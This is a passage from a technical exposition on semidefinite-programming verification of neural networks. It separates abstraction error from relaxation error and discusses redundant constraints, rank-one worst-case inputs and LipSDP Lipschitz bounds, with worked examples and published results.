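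$$\begin{aligned}\tfrac{4}{\sqrt3}-(y_1+y_2)=\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big[&\,r_1r_2-y_1r_1-y_2r_2+(1-x_1^2)+\tfrac13(1-x_2^2)\\&+\tfrac14\big(y_1+y_2-\tfrac4{\sqrt3}\big)^2+\tfrac34\big(y_1-y_2-\tfrac43x_2\big)^2\Big].\end{aligned}$$

The products $y_1r_1$ and $y_2r_2$ are zero by the ReLU equation, and every other term in the bracket is nonnegative. Since $r_1r_2\ge0$ is redundant, the 0.10 improvement is entirely in relaxation error, and 0.31 remains.

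### Bounds on pre-activations

Most verifiers first compute an interval $[l,u]$ for each pre-activation and add $(z-l)(u-z)\ge0$ to the certificate. In a ReLU network with exact descriptions, the abstracted set contains only real runs. A correct bound holds on every real run, so adding it removes nothing from the set, however the bound was computed. Tighter neuron bounds can therefore reduce only relaxation error, which they do by limiting how large the entries of the moment matrix can be.

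That reduction can determine whether the solver finds any bound. Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, bounded the ratio of output length to input length for ReLU networks that simulate a cart balancing a pole. They report that the ReLU conditions without neuron bounds were too weak and made the SDP infeasible. As explained earlier, some finite bound must exist in exact arithmetic on a bounded input set, so the failure was probably numerical. Even so, the ReLU conditions alone already determined the exact answer.

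For tanh, neuron bounds enter the SDP as constraints and also set the slopes of the fitted sector. Tighter bounds can therefore shrink the abstracted set, so a better certified value may come from a reduction in either abstraction error or relaxation error.

Relaxation error in one layer can become abstraction error in the next. Suppose a verifier computes the neuron bounds of a tanh network layer by layer with an SDP. If the relaxation is loose in an early layer, the interval for the next layer is too wide, and so is the sector fitted to that interval. The resulting loss appears in the final certificate as abstraction error. A tighter SDP in the earlier layers could recover this loss, but solving the last SDP more tightly cannot. Exactly described ReLUs do not have this problem, because their description does not depend on the interval.

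### Chords and products of inequalities

The chord inequality that removed the relaxation error in example B is redundant when the ReLU is described exactly. Batten and co-authors added it to an SDP for whole networks in 2021. Their program replaces the large moment matrix with a smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers and requires these matrices to agree where they overlap. According to *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2022), the program without the chord inequalities gives the same bound as the SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues. Any accuracy gained by adding them comes from reducing the relaxation error.

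Lan and colleagues go further and multiply the linear inequalities with each other. If $x_j\ge l_j$ holds in one layer and $y_i\ge l'_i$ in the next, then

$$(y_i-l'_i)(x_j-l_j)\ge0 ,$$

and in the lifted program this is a linear inequality on the moment matrix. A product of two inequalities that the description already contains is always redundant, whatever the activation function. Products of this kind cannot reduce abstraction error, not even in a tanh network.

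For two neighbouring layers of 100 neurons each, the full list in this method has 49,800 inequalities. Lan and colleagues therefore add only a fraction, starting with those for the pairs of neurons joined by the largest weights. On random networks, the first 20% brought most of the improvement. They also tested the method on the first 100 images of MNIST, using trained networks with five and eight hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The table gives the number of images certified with 20% of the products between neighbouring layers and with none. "Symbolic" bounds are tighter than interval bounds because they keep track of how each neuron depends on earlier ones. The last column gives the number of images on which an attack failed, which is the most that any correct verifier could certify.

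| Hidden layers | Neuron bounds | Certified without products | Certified with products | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | interval | 60 | 82 | 91 |
| 5 | symbolic | 75 | 90 | 91 |
| 8 | interval | 22 | 56 | 86 |
| 8 | symbolic | 35 | 70 | 86 |

The figures for symbolic bounds without products come from the 2021 paper by Batten and co-authors. The descriptions of every network and input box were exact, and the products and the better neuron bounds are both redundant, so only relaxation error had kept the additional images from being certified. Only one image is still undecided on the network with five hidden layers. The products raised the solver time per image from about 32 minutes to 55 on that network and from about two hours to three on the deeper one.

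Redundant constraints are not equally useful. Fazlyab and colleagues tried adding the products of the bounds on different input coordinates to a box and found no improvement. Lan and colleagues leave out the products $r_ir_j\ge0$ because, they argue, positive semidefiniteness already implies them. This is true when $i=j$, since the product is then a square, but not for two different neurons. The two-neuron network has a positive semidefinite solution that satisfies all the constraints of Batten and co-authors and has $r_1r_2\approx-0.21$. Including these products might tighten their program further.

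One can also use the SDP's solution to choose which constraints to add. In *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), each round solves the SDP and then looks for a linear inequality that is valid for the original problem but that the current solution violates. The paper reports that the relaxation gap shrinks to zero as the number of rounds increases. Lan and colleagues doubt that this can scale, because every round requires re-solving an SDP that already takes a lot of computation.

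### Couplings and neuron bounds on ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu networks, a standard benchmark from airborne collision avoidance, are ReLU networks with six hidden layers and five outputs. Khalife and colleagues bounded each output from above and below over a box of inputs and averaged the widths of the resulting intervals over the networks. They compared three certificates, each containing all the constraints of the one before.

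The basic certificate has the exact ReLU description and neuron bounds from interval arithmetic. Next, they divide the neurons into blocks of at most ten and couple the neurons within each block. If $w$ collects the entries $r_i$ and $y_i$ of a block, the added constraints have the form

$$w^\top(S+N)\,w\ge0,$$

where $S$ is positive semidefinite and $N$ has no negative entries. The term with $S$ is nonnegative for any $w$, and the term with $N$ is a weighted sum of products such as $y_iy_j$, $y_ir_j$ and $r_ir_j$. The couplings are therefore products of ReLU inequalities, which makes them redundant. They impose within each block part of what the doubly nonnegative relaxation imposes on the whole matrix.

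The last certificate adds tighter neuron bounds. Interval arithmetic ignores the relations between neurons, so Khalife and colleagues account for them by enclosing each layer's outputs in a polytope. They use SDP to compute upper and lower bounds for every neuron and for 25 combinations of neurons chosen for their influence on the next layer. They then bound the next layer's pre-activations with linear programs over this polytope. The resulting intervals were on average 39% narrower than those from interval arithmetic at the fifth hidden layer and 62% narrower at the sixth.

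| Constraints | Average width, first output | Solver time per bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ReLU description, interval bounds | 182.2 | 8.3 s |
| The same with couplings in blocks | 128.2 | 239 s |
| The same with couplings and tighter neuron bounds | 93.1 | 258 s |

The last of these times excludes computing the polytopes, which took from 0.03 seconds per direction at the first layer to 14.2 seconds at the sixth. The other four outputs improved in nearly the same proportions.

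By the redundancy test, the whole narrowing from 182.2 to 93.1 is a reduction in relaxation error. At least 89.1 of the basic certificate's width, or 49%, was therefore relaxation error, because the narrowest interval still contains every output the network can produce. Any excess left in the 93.1 is also relaxation error, but its size is unknown because Khalife and colleagues do not report the true widths. They also did not test the better neuron bounds without the couplings, so the gains of 54.0 in one step and 35.1 in the next depend on the order in which they added the constraints.

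Khalife and colleagues also gave the improved neuron bounds to α-CROWN, the fast verifier based on linear bounds, and its output intervals became about 33% narrower. In α-CROWN, the lines that enclose an unstable ReLU depend on its pre-activation interval, much as the sector for tanh does. Better bounds bring these lines closer to the ReLU's graph, so here they mainly reduce abstraction error, whereas the same bounds for the same networks reduce a different error in the other verifier.

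### An objection: the division depends on how one writes the certificate

All of these examples reduce the relaxation error by adding constraints. Vahedi Noori and colleagues have worked out a complete list of constraints for a single layer of ReLUs, so we can check whether including all of them would eliminate the relaxation error in that case.

Consider a layer with $n$ neurons, pre-activations $z$ and outputs $y$. We look for all symmetric matrices $M$ such that

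$$\begin{bmatrix}z\\y\end{bmatrix}^\top M\begin{bmatrix}z\\y\end{bmatrix}\ge0\qquad\text{for every } z,\text{ with } y=\max(0,z) .$$

These quadratics have no linear or constant terms. Fix which neurons are active, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with 1 for an active neuron and −1 for an inactive one. If $a$ is the vector of absolute values of $z$, then $z=Da$ and $y=\tfrac12(I+D)a$, so the quadratic form equals $a^\top M_Da$ with

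$$M_D=\begin{bmatrix}D\\ \tfrac12(I+D)\end{bmatrix}^\top M\begin{bmatrix}D\\ \tfrac12(I+D)\end{bmatrix}.$$

As $a$ ranges over all nonnegative vectors, $z$ ranges over all pre-activations with this pattern of activity. A matrix is copositive if its quadratic form is nonnegative on all nonnegative vectors. Hence $M$ gives a valid constraint exactly when $M_D$ is copositive for each of the $2^n$ patterns $D$. For one neuron and $M=\begin{bmatrix}p&q\\q&s\end{bmatrix}$, this means $p\ge0$ when the neuron is inactive and $p+2q+s\ge0$ when it is active.

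If a true property of the layer has the form of such a quadratic inequality, its matrix is in this set. An S-procedure that may use every matrix in the set can therefore certify the property with that matrix alone, using a multiplier of 1, and there is no relaxation error.

The problem is still hard because the solver must check that all the matrices $M_D$ are copositive before it may use a matrix, and testing even one matrix for copositivity is co-NP-complete. The usual substitute requires each $M_D$ to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix without negative entries. This condition is exact only for up to four neurons, and the number of patterns still doubles with each added neuron.

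Within these limits, the longer list can help a great deal. Vahedi Noori and colleagues analysed a feedback system containing four ReLUs and a gain that scales their influence. The SDP proved the system stable for gains up to about 0.70 with the ReLU equations and the products of ReLU inequalities, and up to about 1.10 with the complete set. Both lists permit the same pairs $(z,y)$, namely those on the graph of ReLU and their mirror images $(-z,-y)$, because a quadratic without linear terms has the same value at $(z,y)$ and $(-z,-y)$. The additional constraints are therefore redundant, and the wider range of gains proved stable comes entirely from a tighter relaxation.

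Completeness for a layer also stops short of completeness for a verification problem, which has an input set and usually a linear objective. In the two-neuron network, the complete set gives no better bound than the product $r_1r_2\ge0$ does. To see why, average the real runs of the network at these inputs:

| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | Outputs $(y_1,y_2)$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| $(\tfrac43,\ 0)$ | $(\tfrac43,\ \tfrac43)$ | $\tfrac12$ |
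| $(\tfrac{\sqrt2}3,\ \sqrt2)$ | $(\tfrac{4\sqrt2}3,\ 0)$ | $\tfrac14$ |
| $(\tfrac{\sqrt2}3,\ -\sqrt2)$ | $(0,\ \tfrac{4\sqrt2}3)$ | $\tfrac14$ |

All these inputs lie outside the box, but the averages of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ are both 1, so the lifted input constraints hold. Consider a moment matrix whose second-order entries are the average products over these runs, and whose first-order entries are $G[x_1]=\tfrac{5}{3\sqrt3}$, $G[x_2]=0$ and $G[y_1]=G[y_2]=\tfrac2{\sqrt3}$. The matrix is positive semidefinite and satisfies $y_i\ge0$ and $y_i\ge z_i$, and the objective there equals $4/\sqrt3$. Every quadratic constraint without linear terms that is valid for ReLU holds on the three runs and therefore on their average, so none can exclude this matrix, and a relaxation error of 0.31 remains. The constraint $r_1(1+x_2)\ge0$, a product that involves the input set, excludes the matrix because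 the product's value there is about −0.14.

The objection is right that relaxation error depends on the list of constraints and the kind of proof the solver can search for, not only on the network. A figure for it therefore means little unless we name the SDP. But the division between the two errors is not arbitrary. The abstracted value depends only on which points satisfy the constraints, so two lists that permit the same points have the same abstraction error. Once we fix the abstracted set and an SDP that a computer can solve, both errors are definite numbers.

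In principle, one could list every quadratic inequality that is valid for the whole network on the given input set. The relaxation error would then be zero because the safety bound would be on the list, but deciding whether the bound belongs on the list is the original verification problem.

### Dropping constraints for speed

The redundancy test also applies when a verifier leaves out a constraint and its multiplier to save time. If the constraint was redundant, the abstraction error stays the same and only the relaxation error can rise. For example, this is the case when DeepSDP omits the slope constraints in a ReLU network, which cuts the number of multipliers from order $n^2$ to order $n$. In a tanh network described by sectors, the same omission can enlarge the abstracted set and raise the abstraction error as well.

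Chordal decomposition saves time without dropping any constraint. In DeepSDP's matrix inequality, most entries that join distant layers are zero as long as each constraint involves only neighbouring layers. Xue and colleagues prove that the large matrix is negative semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of smaller negative semidefinite matrices, each covering two neighbouring layers, the last hidden layer and the constant. The constraints, multipliers and certified value stay the same, so neither error changes. For one of their cart-and-pole networks, with twelve hidden layers of 40 neurons, DeepSDP ran out of memory on a matrix with 485 rows. The decomposition replaces that matrix with smaller ones of at most 121 rows.

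The simple decomposition is not always faster than the original SDP. When Xue and colleagues used a software package to convert the original SDP to its dual before solving, it often ran more than ten times faster, and was then faster than the simple decomposition on most of the larger networks. They obtained the best scaling by splitting the smaller matrices a second time. This second split sets some of the matrices' entries to zero. Xue and colleagues only conjecture that it loses no accuracy, although they saw no loss in their experiments. Any loss would be relaxation error, because the constraints on the network stay the same.

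The exactness theorem compares the decomposition with a version of DeepSDP that has no slope constraints between distant layers. Such constraints would fill in the zero entries that the decomposition relies on. Fazlyab and colleagues found these same constraints the most useful in deep networks, so dropping them to make the faster decomposition possible may still loosen the bound.

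## Can the SDP's solution show which error is at work?

The redundancy test explains a change between two certificates, but a user often has only one. The optimal moment matrix can then sometimes show how much of the gap is abstraction error and how much is relaxation error. If the matrix has rank one, it encodes a single point, and running the network on that point's input shows whether the network can produce the point.

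### Reading a point from the moment matrix

The test has three steps.

1. Solve the SDP and take the optimal moment matrix $G$. If the solver works on DeepSDP, $G$ is the dual variable of the matrix inequality, which standard solvers return along with the multipliers.
2. Check the rank of $G$. If it is one, the last column of $G$ is a vector $v=(x^0,\dots,x^\ell,1)$ with $G=vv^\top$. This $v$ is a point of the abstracted set that attains the certified value, so $p_{\rm abs}=p_{\rm cert}$ and the relaxation error is zero.
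3. Run the real network on $x^0$ and compare its hidden values with those in $v$. If they agree and $x^0$ lies in $\mathcal X$, the bound is exact and $x^0$ is a worst-case input. If they disagree, $v$ is spurious, and any gap is abstraction error.

A spurious point does not by itself prove a gap, because some other input might reach the same value. If $G$ is the only optimal moment matrix, no other input can do so, because running the network on that input would give a second optimal moment matrix.

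When the constraints describe the activation functions and the input set exactly, the third step always succeeds, so a rank-one solution is enough to prove that the bound is exact.

### Example C: a spurious point

Return to the neuron of example A, described only by the sector constraint, and maximise $-y$. The true value is 0 and the certified value is 1, with the certificate

$$1-(-y)=y(x-y)+\tfrac13(x+1)(2-x)+\Big(y+1-\tfrac{x+1}2\Big)^2+\tfrac1{12}(x+1)^2 .$$

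At an optimal moment matrix the left side averages to zero. No term on the right can have a negative average, so both squares must average to zero as well. They vanish together only at $x=y=-1$, so the optimal moment matrix is unique:

$$G=\begin{bmatrix}1&1&-1\\1&1&-1\\-1&-1&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}-1\\-1\\1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}-1\\-1\\1\end{bmatrix}^\top .$$

The SDP's solution has rank one, so the relaxation error is zero. But ReLU maps −1 to 0, so the point $(-1,-1)$ is spurious. The whole gap of 1 is therefore abstraction error, and adding the constraint $y\ge0$ removes it.

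If we maximise $y$ instead, the only solution is the rank-one point $(2,2)$. This point is a real run of the network, so the test proves that the bound is exact.

### Spurious points and other activation functions

The point $(-1,-1)$ is an input-output pair of a different neuron, $y=x$, whose activation function also lies in the sector $[0,1]$. *On Dual of LMIs for Absolute Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Feedback Systems* (Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in control theory to prove that a system is unstable.

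The system is a feedback loop. A linear part produces signals $z_1,\dots,z_m$, the same scalar function $\varphi$ acts on each, and the results $w_i=\varphi(z_i)$ return to the linear part. A certificate proves the loop stable for every $\varphi$ with $\varphi(0)=0$ and slopes between 0 and 1. If no certificate exists, the dual SDP has a nonzero solution. When that solution has rank one, it encodes a state of the system and $m$ pairs $(z_i,w_i)$. The dual constraints ensure that every chord between two pairs, or between a pair and the origin, has a slope in $[0,1]$. Joining the pairs and the origin by straight lines therefore gives a permitted $\varphi$. With this $\varphi$, a loop that starts at the encoded state stays there instead of returning to zero, so it is not stable. The theorem assumes that the direct gain from $w$ to $z$ is below one.

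In a numerical example with four copies of $\varphi$, the pairs are roughly $(-0.44,-0.12)$, $(-0.13,-0.09)$, $(0.42,0)$ and $(0.80,0.01)$, and the state is $(0.73,1.57)$. A simulation from $(-0.5,-0.5)$ converges to zero, so it alone would have missed the problem. A second example allows only odd functions. The extracted function is zero near the origin, then rises and levels off at about ±0.11.

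The same interpolation works for feedforward networks. Suppose a certificate describes the activation function only by the sector $[0,1]$ and the slope constraints between all pairs of neurons. Then every point of the abstracted set is a real run of a network with the same weights and some activation function with slopes in $[0,1]$. For a tanh network, the abstraction error of this description is the amount by which the worst-case value over all such activation functions exceeds the worst-case value for tanh.

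### Worst-case inputs for ReLU networks

*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) applies the test to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The paper bounds how far the output can move when the input moves a Euclidean distance of at most $\epsilon$ from a reference input. It calls this output distance the local Lipschitz constant, although it is not a ratio. The square of this distance is quadratic in the outputs and therefore linear in $G$, so the test works as before. The paper's description contains the three ReLU conditions and products of ReLU inequalities, so it is exact.

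On a random network with three inputs, six ReLUs and three outputs, the bound for $\epsilon=0.1$ was 0.1088. The solution had rank one, and the input it encoded moved the real output by 0.1088.

They also tested an MNIST classifier with 500 ReLUs, which was too large for the SDP. Within the ball, a neuron's pre-activation can change by at most $\epsilon$ times the length of its row of weights. By this bound, many neurons either stay active throughout the ball and are therefore linear there, or stay inactive and contribute nothing. Removing both kinds leaves the network's output on the ball unchanged. For $\epsilon=0.1$, only 26 ReLUs remained. The SDP took 2,289 seconds and returned 0.1416 with a rank-one solution, and the image encoded in that solution changed the original network's output by the same amount.

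This figure was small enough to prove the image safe, because the correct class led by 0.2101 and reversing that lead requires the output to move by at least $0.2101/\sqrt2\approx0.1485$.

Ebihara and colleagues warn that their exactness theorem does not carry over to other lists of constraints, such as slope constraints alone or DeepSDP's list. They are right about slope constraints alone, because a rank-one point may then come from a different activation function. But DeepSDP's list includes the three ReLU conditions, which force any rank-one point to be a real run of the network.

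### Why a higher rank is inconclusive

If the relaxation error is zero, a rank-one solution always exists, because any best point $v$ of the abstracted set gives the optimal matrix $vv^\top$. The solver may return a different one. Consider two neurons that together compute $|x|$:

$$y_1=\max(0,x),\qquad y_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad -1\le x\le1,$$

and maximise $y_1+y_2$. The true value is 1, at $x=1$ and at $x=-1$. In the geometric picture, the two outputs are at most $\tfrac12(\|\vec x\|+\vec x\cdot\vec e)$ and $\tfrac12(\|\vec x\|-\vec x\cdot\vec e)$. They add up to at most $\|\vec x\|\le1$, so the certified value is exact.

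Each of the two best runs gives a rank-one solution, but their average is also optimal and has rank two. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) notes that interior-point methods, the usual solvers for SDPs, converge to a solution of the highest rank. Here they return the even average, with $G[x]=0$ and $G[y_1]=G[y_2]=\tfrac12$. The input read from this matrix is 0, where the network's output is at its lowest. Example B's solution also has rank two, and its relaxation error is $\tfrac1{12}$, so we cannot tell the two cases apart by rank alone.

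Scherer (2005), in *On Numerically Verifiable Exactness of Multiplier Relaxations*, found the same effect in robust control. He maximised

$$f(\delta)=-\frac13+\frac{\delta^2-\delta^4}{1-\delta^2+\delta^4}\qquad\text{over } -1\le\delta\le1,$$

which reaches its maximum of 0 at $\delta\approx\pm0.71$. The relaxation gave the correct maximum, but the dual solution had rank two and pointed to $\delta=0$, where $f$ is at its minimum. After he perturbed the function slightly so that only one maximiser remained, the test confirmed exactness and found that maximiser.

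The same remedy works for the two neurons. Adding $0.01x$ to the objective makes $x=1$ the only solution, and the real network's output there equals the original certified value of 1. The remedy may fail in other cases, because some optimal matrices may not be averages of actual points, and the perturbation may select one of those.

Scherer's test for exactness is more general than a rank check. In his problems an unknown component $\Delta$ turns a signal $q$ into $p=\Delta q$, and the dual solution contains averages of products of such signals. The test solves a second SDP to look for one permitted $\Delta_0$ that satisfies $p=\Delta_0q$ throughout the dual solution. If it exists, the bound is exact and $\Delta_0$ is a worst case. Scherer notes in *LMI relaxations in robust control (tutorial)* that for many relaxations a rank-one solution always passes, and that the test often succeeds at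 higher rank too. He calls a relaxation verifiably exact if every optimal dual solution passes, so that it does not matter which one the solver returns. Roughly, this requires a unique worst case. In *Robust Performance Analysis of Uncertain LTI Systems*, Ebihara, Onishi and Hagiwara (2009) also used the dual problem to verify exactness, for linear systems with uncertain parameters.

### Numerical rank

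A solver works with rounded numbers, so eigenvalues that should be zero come out small but nonzero. Zhang counts a matrix as rank one if its largest eigenvalue is more than 1,000 times the second largest. This ratio depends on the scale of the variables, however, so a fixed threshold can mislead when the input set is small and far from the origin.

The MNIST test above is such a case. The reference image has length 9.97, so the input part of the moment matrix has a largest eigenvalue of about 100. The ball constraint limits the input's variance to $0.1^2=0.01$, which also limits the second eigenvalue of that part. The ratio therefore exceeds 9,000 for every feasible moment matrix, whether or not it is close to a single point on the scale of the ball.

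It is safer to subtract the average first. Let $\bar v$ be the last column of $G$ and let $C=G-\bar v\bar v^\top$, the covariance matrix of the points in the average. It is zero exactly when $G$ has rank one. For a constraint $v^\top Mv\ge0$,

$$\bar v^\top M\bar v=\operatorname{tr}(MG)-\operatorname{tr}(MC)\ \ge\ -\|M\|\operatorname{tr}(C),$$

where $\|M\|$ is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue of $M$. A small covariance therefore means that $\bar v$ nearly satisfies every constraint. If the objective is linear, $\bar v$ also attains the certified value exactly.

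Nearly satisfying the constraints does not by itself bound the relaxation error, but Scherer gives a bound for his test. If the equation for $\Delta_0$ holds only up to a residual $\nu_0$, the relaxation overestimates the optimum by at most $\nu_0(1+\xi)r$, where $\xi$ bounds the size of the feasible decision variables and $r$ depends only on the problem's data.

For a neural network, a simpler check is to run the network on the input in $\bar v$. A box or ball contains this average input, so the resulting output cannot exceed the true value. If the output matches the certified value, the bound is exact regardless of the eigenvalues. The matching figures of 0.1416 are therefore stronger evidence than the numerical rank.

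### When a single neuron has a rank-one solution

For the largest or smallest output of a single ReLU neuron, the exactness theorem by Azuma and colleagues requires the centre of the pre-activation interval to be nonnegative, for geometric reasons.

Let the pre-activation $z$ range over $[l,u]$ with $u>0$ and centre $m=(l+u)/2$, and let $a=\vec z\cdot\vec e$. The interval constraint is $\|\vec z\|^2\le2ma-lu$, so the largest output for a given $a$ is

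$$\tfrac12\Big(a+\sqrt{2ma-lu}\Big).$$

If $m\ge0$, both terms are largest at $a=u$, where $\vec z$ has length $u$ and is parallel to $\vec e$. The solution then has rank one, and the bound is $u$, the true value. If $m<0$, the square root grows as $a$ falls, and a vector not parallel to $\vec e$ may give a larger value. On $[-5,1]$ the maximum is at $a=\tfrac14$ with $\|\vec z\|=2$, which gives a bound of 1.125 when the true value is 1. By the same formula, the bound on the largest output is exact whenever $l\ge-3u$, so the condition on the centre is sufficient but not necessary.

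For a layer of neurons whose inputs range over a box, the proof by Azuma and colleagues assumes that the weight matrix is the identity. Rescaling the inputs extends the proof to diagonal matrices with nonzero diagonal entries. The objective must be linear in the outputs, and the condition on the centre applies to each neuron.

### A counterexample for ellipsoids

The theorem by Azuma and colleagues for ellipsoidal input sets places no condition on the weights, and it is false in general. Take the unit disc $x_1^2+x_2^2\le1$ and six neurons without biases, with pre-activations $\pm z_k$, where

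$$z_k=x_1\cos\tfrac{k\pi}3+x_2\sin\tfrac{k\pi}3,\qquad k=0,1,2 .$$

The six outputs add up to $|z_0|+|z_1|+|z_2|$, whose maximum on the disc is 2, for example at $(1,0)$. In the SDP, each pair of neurons can contribute $\|\vec z_k\|$, as in the network for $|x|$. Choosing $\vec x_1$ and $\vec x_2$ perpendicular to each other and to $\vec e$, each with length $1/\sqrt2$, makes every $\|\vec z_k\|$ equal to $1/\sqrt2$. The certified value is $3/\sqrt2\approx2.12$, so the relaxation error is about 0.12. This solution also satisfies the slope constraints and all products of two ReLU inequalities, so adding those would not lower the certified value.

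The first stage of the proof writes the best input vectors as combinations of $\vec e$ and the output vectors, with coefficients that depend on the outputs. The second stage replaces the outputs by their projections on $\vec e$ but wrongly treats the coefficients as constants.

### Successive projections

Zhang studies a different problem with the same ReLU constraints. Given an input $\hat x$ and a target output $\hat z$, he asks for the smallest change to the input that brings the network's output within distance $\rho$ of the target. The SDP gives a lower bound on the size of that change. He calls the SDP tight only if its rank-one solution is unique, because an interior-point method would not otherwise find that solution.

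For one neuron, the SDP amounts to two projections. With $\vec x$ fixed, the ReLU constraints confine the output vector to a spherical cap, and the first projection finds the point of the cap nearest to $\hat z\vec e$. If $\hat z>\rho$, the vectors $\vec x$ for which this distance is at most $\rho$ form a region with a hyperboloid as its lower boundary, where

$$\|\hat z\vec e-\tfrac12\vec x\|-\|\tfrac12\vec x\|=\rho .$$

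The second projection maps $\hat x\vec e$ to the nearest point of this region. If that point lies on the axis through $\vec e$, the solution has rank one. If $\hat x$ is too far below the region, the nearest point is on the side of the hyperboloid, and the relaxation is loose.

For example, let $\hat x=-1$ and $\hat z=1$. The SDP is loose exactly when $\tfrac12\le\rho<1$. At $\rho=0.75$, the neuron must output at least 0.25, so the input has to move by at least 1.25, but the SDP's lower bound on this distance is only 1.146. The average input in the SDP's solution is $-0.125$, where the real neuron outputs 0.

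Zhang extends the argument to a layer $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$ in which the rows of $W$ are linearly independent. Let $\hat z_{\min}$ be the smallest entry of the target and $\kappa=\|W\|^2\,\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty$. The SDP is tight if

$$\rho<\frac{\hat z_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|W\hat x-\hat z\|_\infty<\frac{\hat z_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa}.$$

The target must therefore have every neuron active, and the reference input must not be too far away. The SDP is also tight in the trivial case where $\hat x$ already meets the target.

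An ordinary attack only has to push the output across the boundary between two classes, which corresponds to a ball of infinite radius. In one test with 50 hidden neurons, Zhang approximated the boundary by balls of increasing radius. The SDP was tight for radii from 0.07 to 0.4 and for radii of 60 or more, and loose in between.

Zhang solved 1,000 instances for each setting on a convolutional MNIST network. The share with a rank-one solution reached 100% when he used only the first layer, but it was zero with two or more layers.

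Adding a second layer that doesn't change the network's output can make the SDP inexact. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x))=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the two-layer version of the one-neuron problem has the same true answer. But the first layer's output must now lie in a region bounded by a hyperboloid instead of a ball, so a tilted vector can be optimal. With $\hat x=-1$, $\hat z=1$ and $\rho=0.4$, the SDP gives the exact answer, 1.6, for one layer but only 1.43 for two.

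## How do the two errors appear in Lipschitz certificates?

A Lipschitz certificate bounds how fast a network's output can change, wherever the input lies. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(\tilde x)\|\le L\,\|x-\tilde x\|\quad\text{for all inputs } x,\tilde x ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is Euclidean length. If a classifier's correct class leads by $m$ at some input, no change shorter than $m/(\sqrt2L)$ can alter the classification, so one bound on $L$ gives a guarantee at every input. The standard certificate for $L$ has abstraction error even for ReLU networks, because it describes only the differences between two runs.

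### The LipSDP certificate

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this certificate, called LipSDP. Take two runs of the network and write $\Delta$ for the difference between them. If the activation function has slopes between 0 and 1, slope restriction gives at every neuron

$$\Delta y_i\,(\Delta z_i-\Delta y_i)\ge0 .$$

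For one hidden layer, LipSDP minimises $\rho$ over diagonal matrices $T$ of nonnegative multipliers $\lambda_i$, subject to

$$\begin{bmatrix}-\rho I & W^{0\top}T\\ TW^0 & -2T+W^{1\top}W^1\end{bmatrix}\preceq0 .$$

Multiplying by $(\Delta x,\Delta y)$ on both sides turns this into

$$2\sum_i\lambda_i\,\Delta y_i(\Delta z_i-\Delta y_i)+\|\Delta f\|^2-\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2\le0 .$$

The sum is nonnegative, so $\|\Delta f\|\le\sqrt\rho\,\|\Delta x\|$, and $\sqrt\rho$ is the certified Lipschitz bound. The same argument applies to deeper networks. LipSDP-Neuron uses one multiplier per neuron, and the faster LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer. LipSDP-Network adds constraints between neurons that later turned out to be invalid.

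### Slopes that cannot occur together

The constraint at each neuron requires that $\Delta y_i=s_i\,\Delta z_i$ for some slope $s_i$ in $[0,1]$. For a single ReLU this loses nothing, because chords of its graph can have any slope from 0 to 1. The loss arises between neurons, because the same two inputs determine all the slopes, but the constraints let each slope vary independently of the others.

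The identity function, written as a ReLU network, is a simple case:

$$f(x)=\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)=x .$$

Its Lipschitz constant is 1. The output changes by $(s_1+s_2)\,\Delta x$, so in any real pair of runs $s_1+s_2=1$. The slope constraints also permit $s_1=s_2=1$, which gives a constant of 2. LipSDP returns exactly 2, with the certificate

$$4\Delta x^2-\Delta f^2=4\Delta y_1(\Delta x-\Delta y_1)+4\Delta y_2(-\Delta x-\Delta y_2)+(2\Delta x-\Delta y_1+\Delta y_2)^2+2(\Delta y_1+\Delta y_2)^2 .$$

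The abstraction error is therefore 1 and the relaxation error is 0.

The missing information is the biases, which cancel when we subtract one run from the other. If both neurons have a bias of 1, the same weights give $\max(0,x+1)-\max(0,1-x)$, which equals $2x$ near zero. LipSDP solves the same problem for both networks, so it cannot return less than 2 for either. The local bounds by Ebihara and colleagues avoid this loss because they fix one run and describe the ReLUs of the other exactly.

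### True, formal and certified constants

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, give a name to the value that free slopes produce. The formal Lipschitz constant is

$$L_{\rm form}=\max\ \big\|W^\ell D_\ell W^{\ell-1}D_{\ell-1}\cdots D_1W^0\big\| ,$$

where each $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix of slopes and every slope ranges over $[0,1]$ independently. This is the abstracted value of LipSDP-Neuron, since its constraints permit exactly these combinations. Hence

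$$L_{\rm true}\ \le\ L_{\rm form}\ \le\ \sqrt\rho ,$$

with abstraction error in the first step and relaxation error in the second.

For ReLU networks, the formal constant is also the largest Lipschitz constant of any network with the given weights, whatever its biases. The norm is convex in each slope separately, so some combination of zeros and ones attains the maximum. We can choose biases that make the pre-activations at $x=0$ equal to 1 where the slope is one and −1 where it is zero, so that near $x=0$ the network is linear with exactly those slopes. Therefore, no valid certificate that uses only the weights can give a smaller bound.

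With one hidden layer, the abstraction error is zero whenever the rows of $W^0$ are linearly independent. The pre-activations $W^0x+b^0$ then take every possible value as $x$ varies, so every combination of active neurons occurs. The identity network has one input and two neurons, so the rows of its $W^0$ are linearly dependent.

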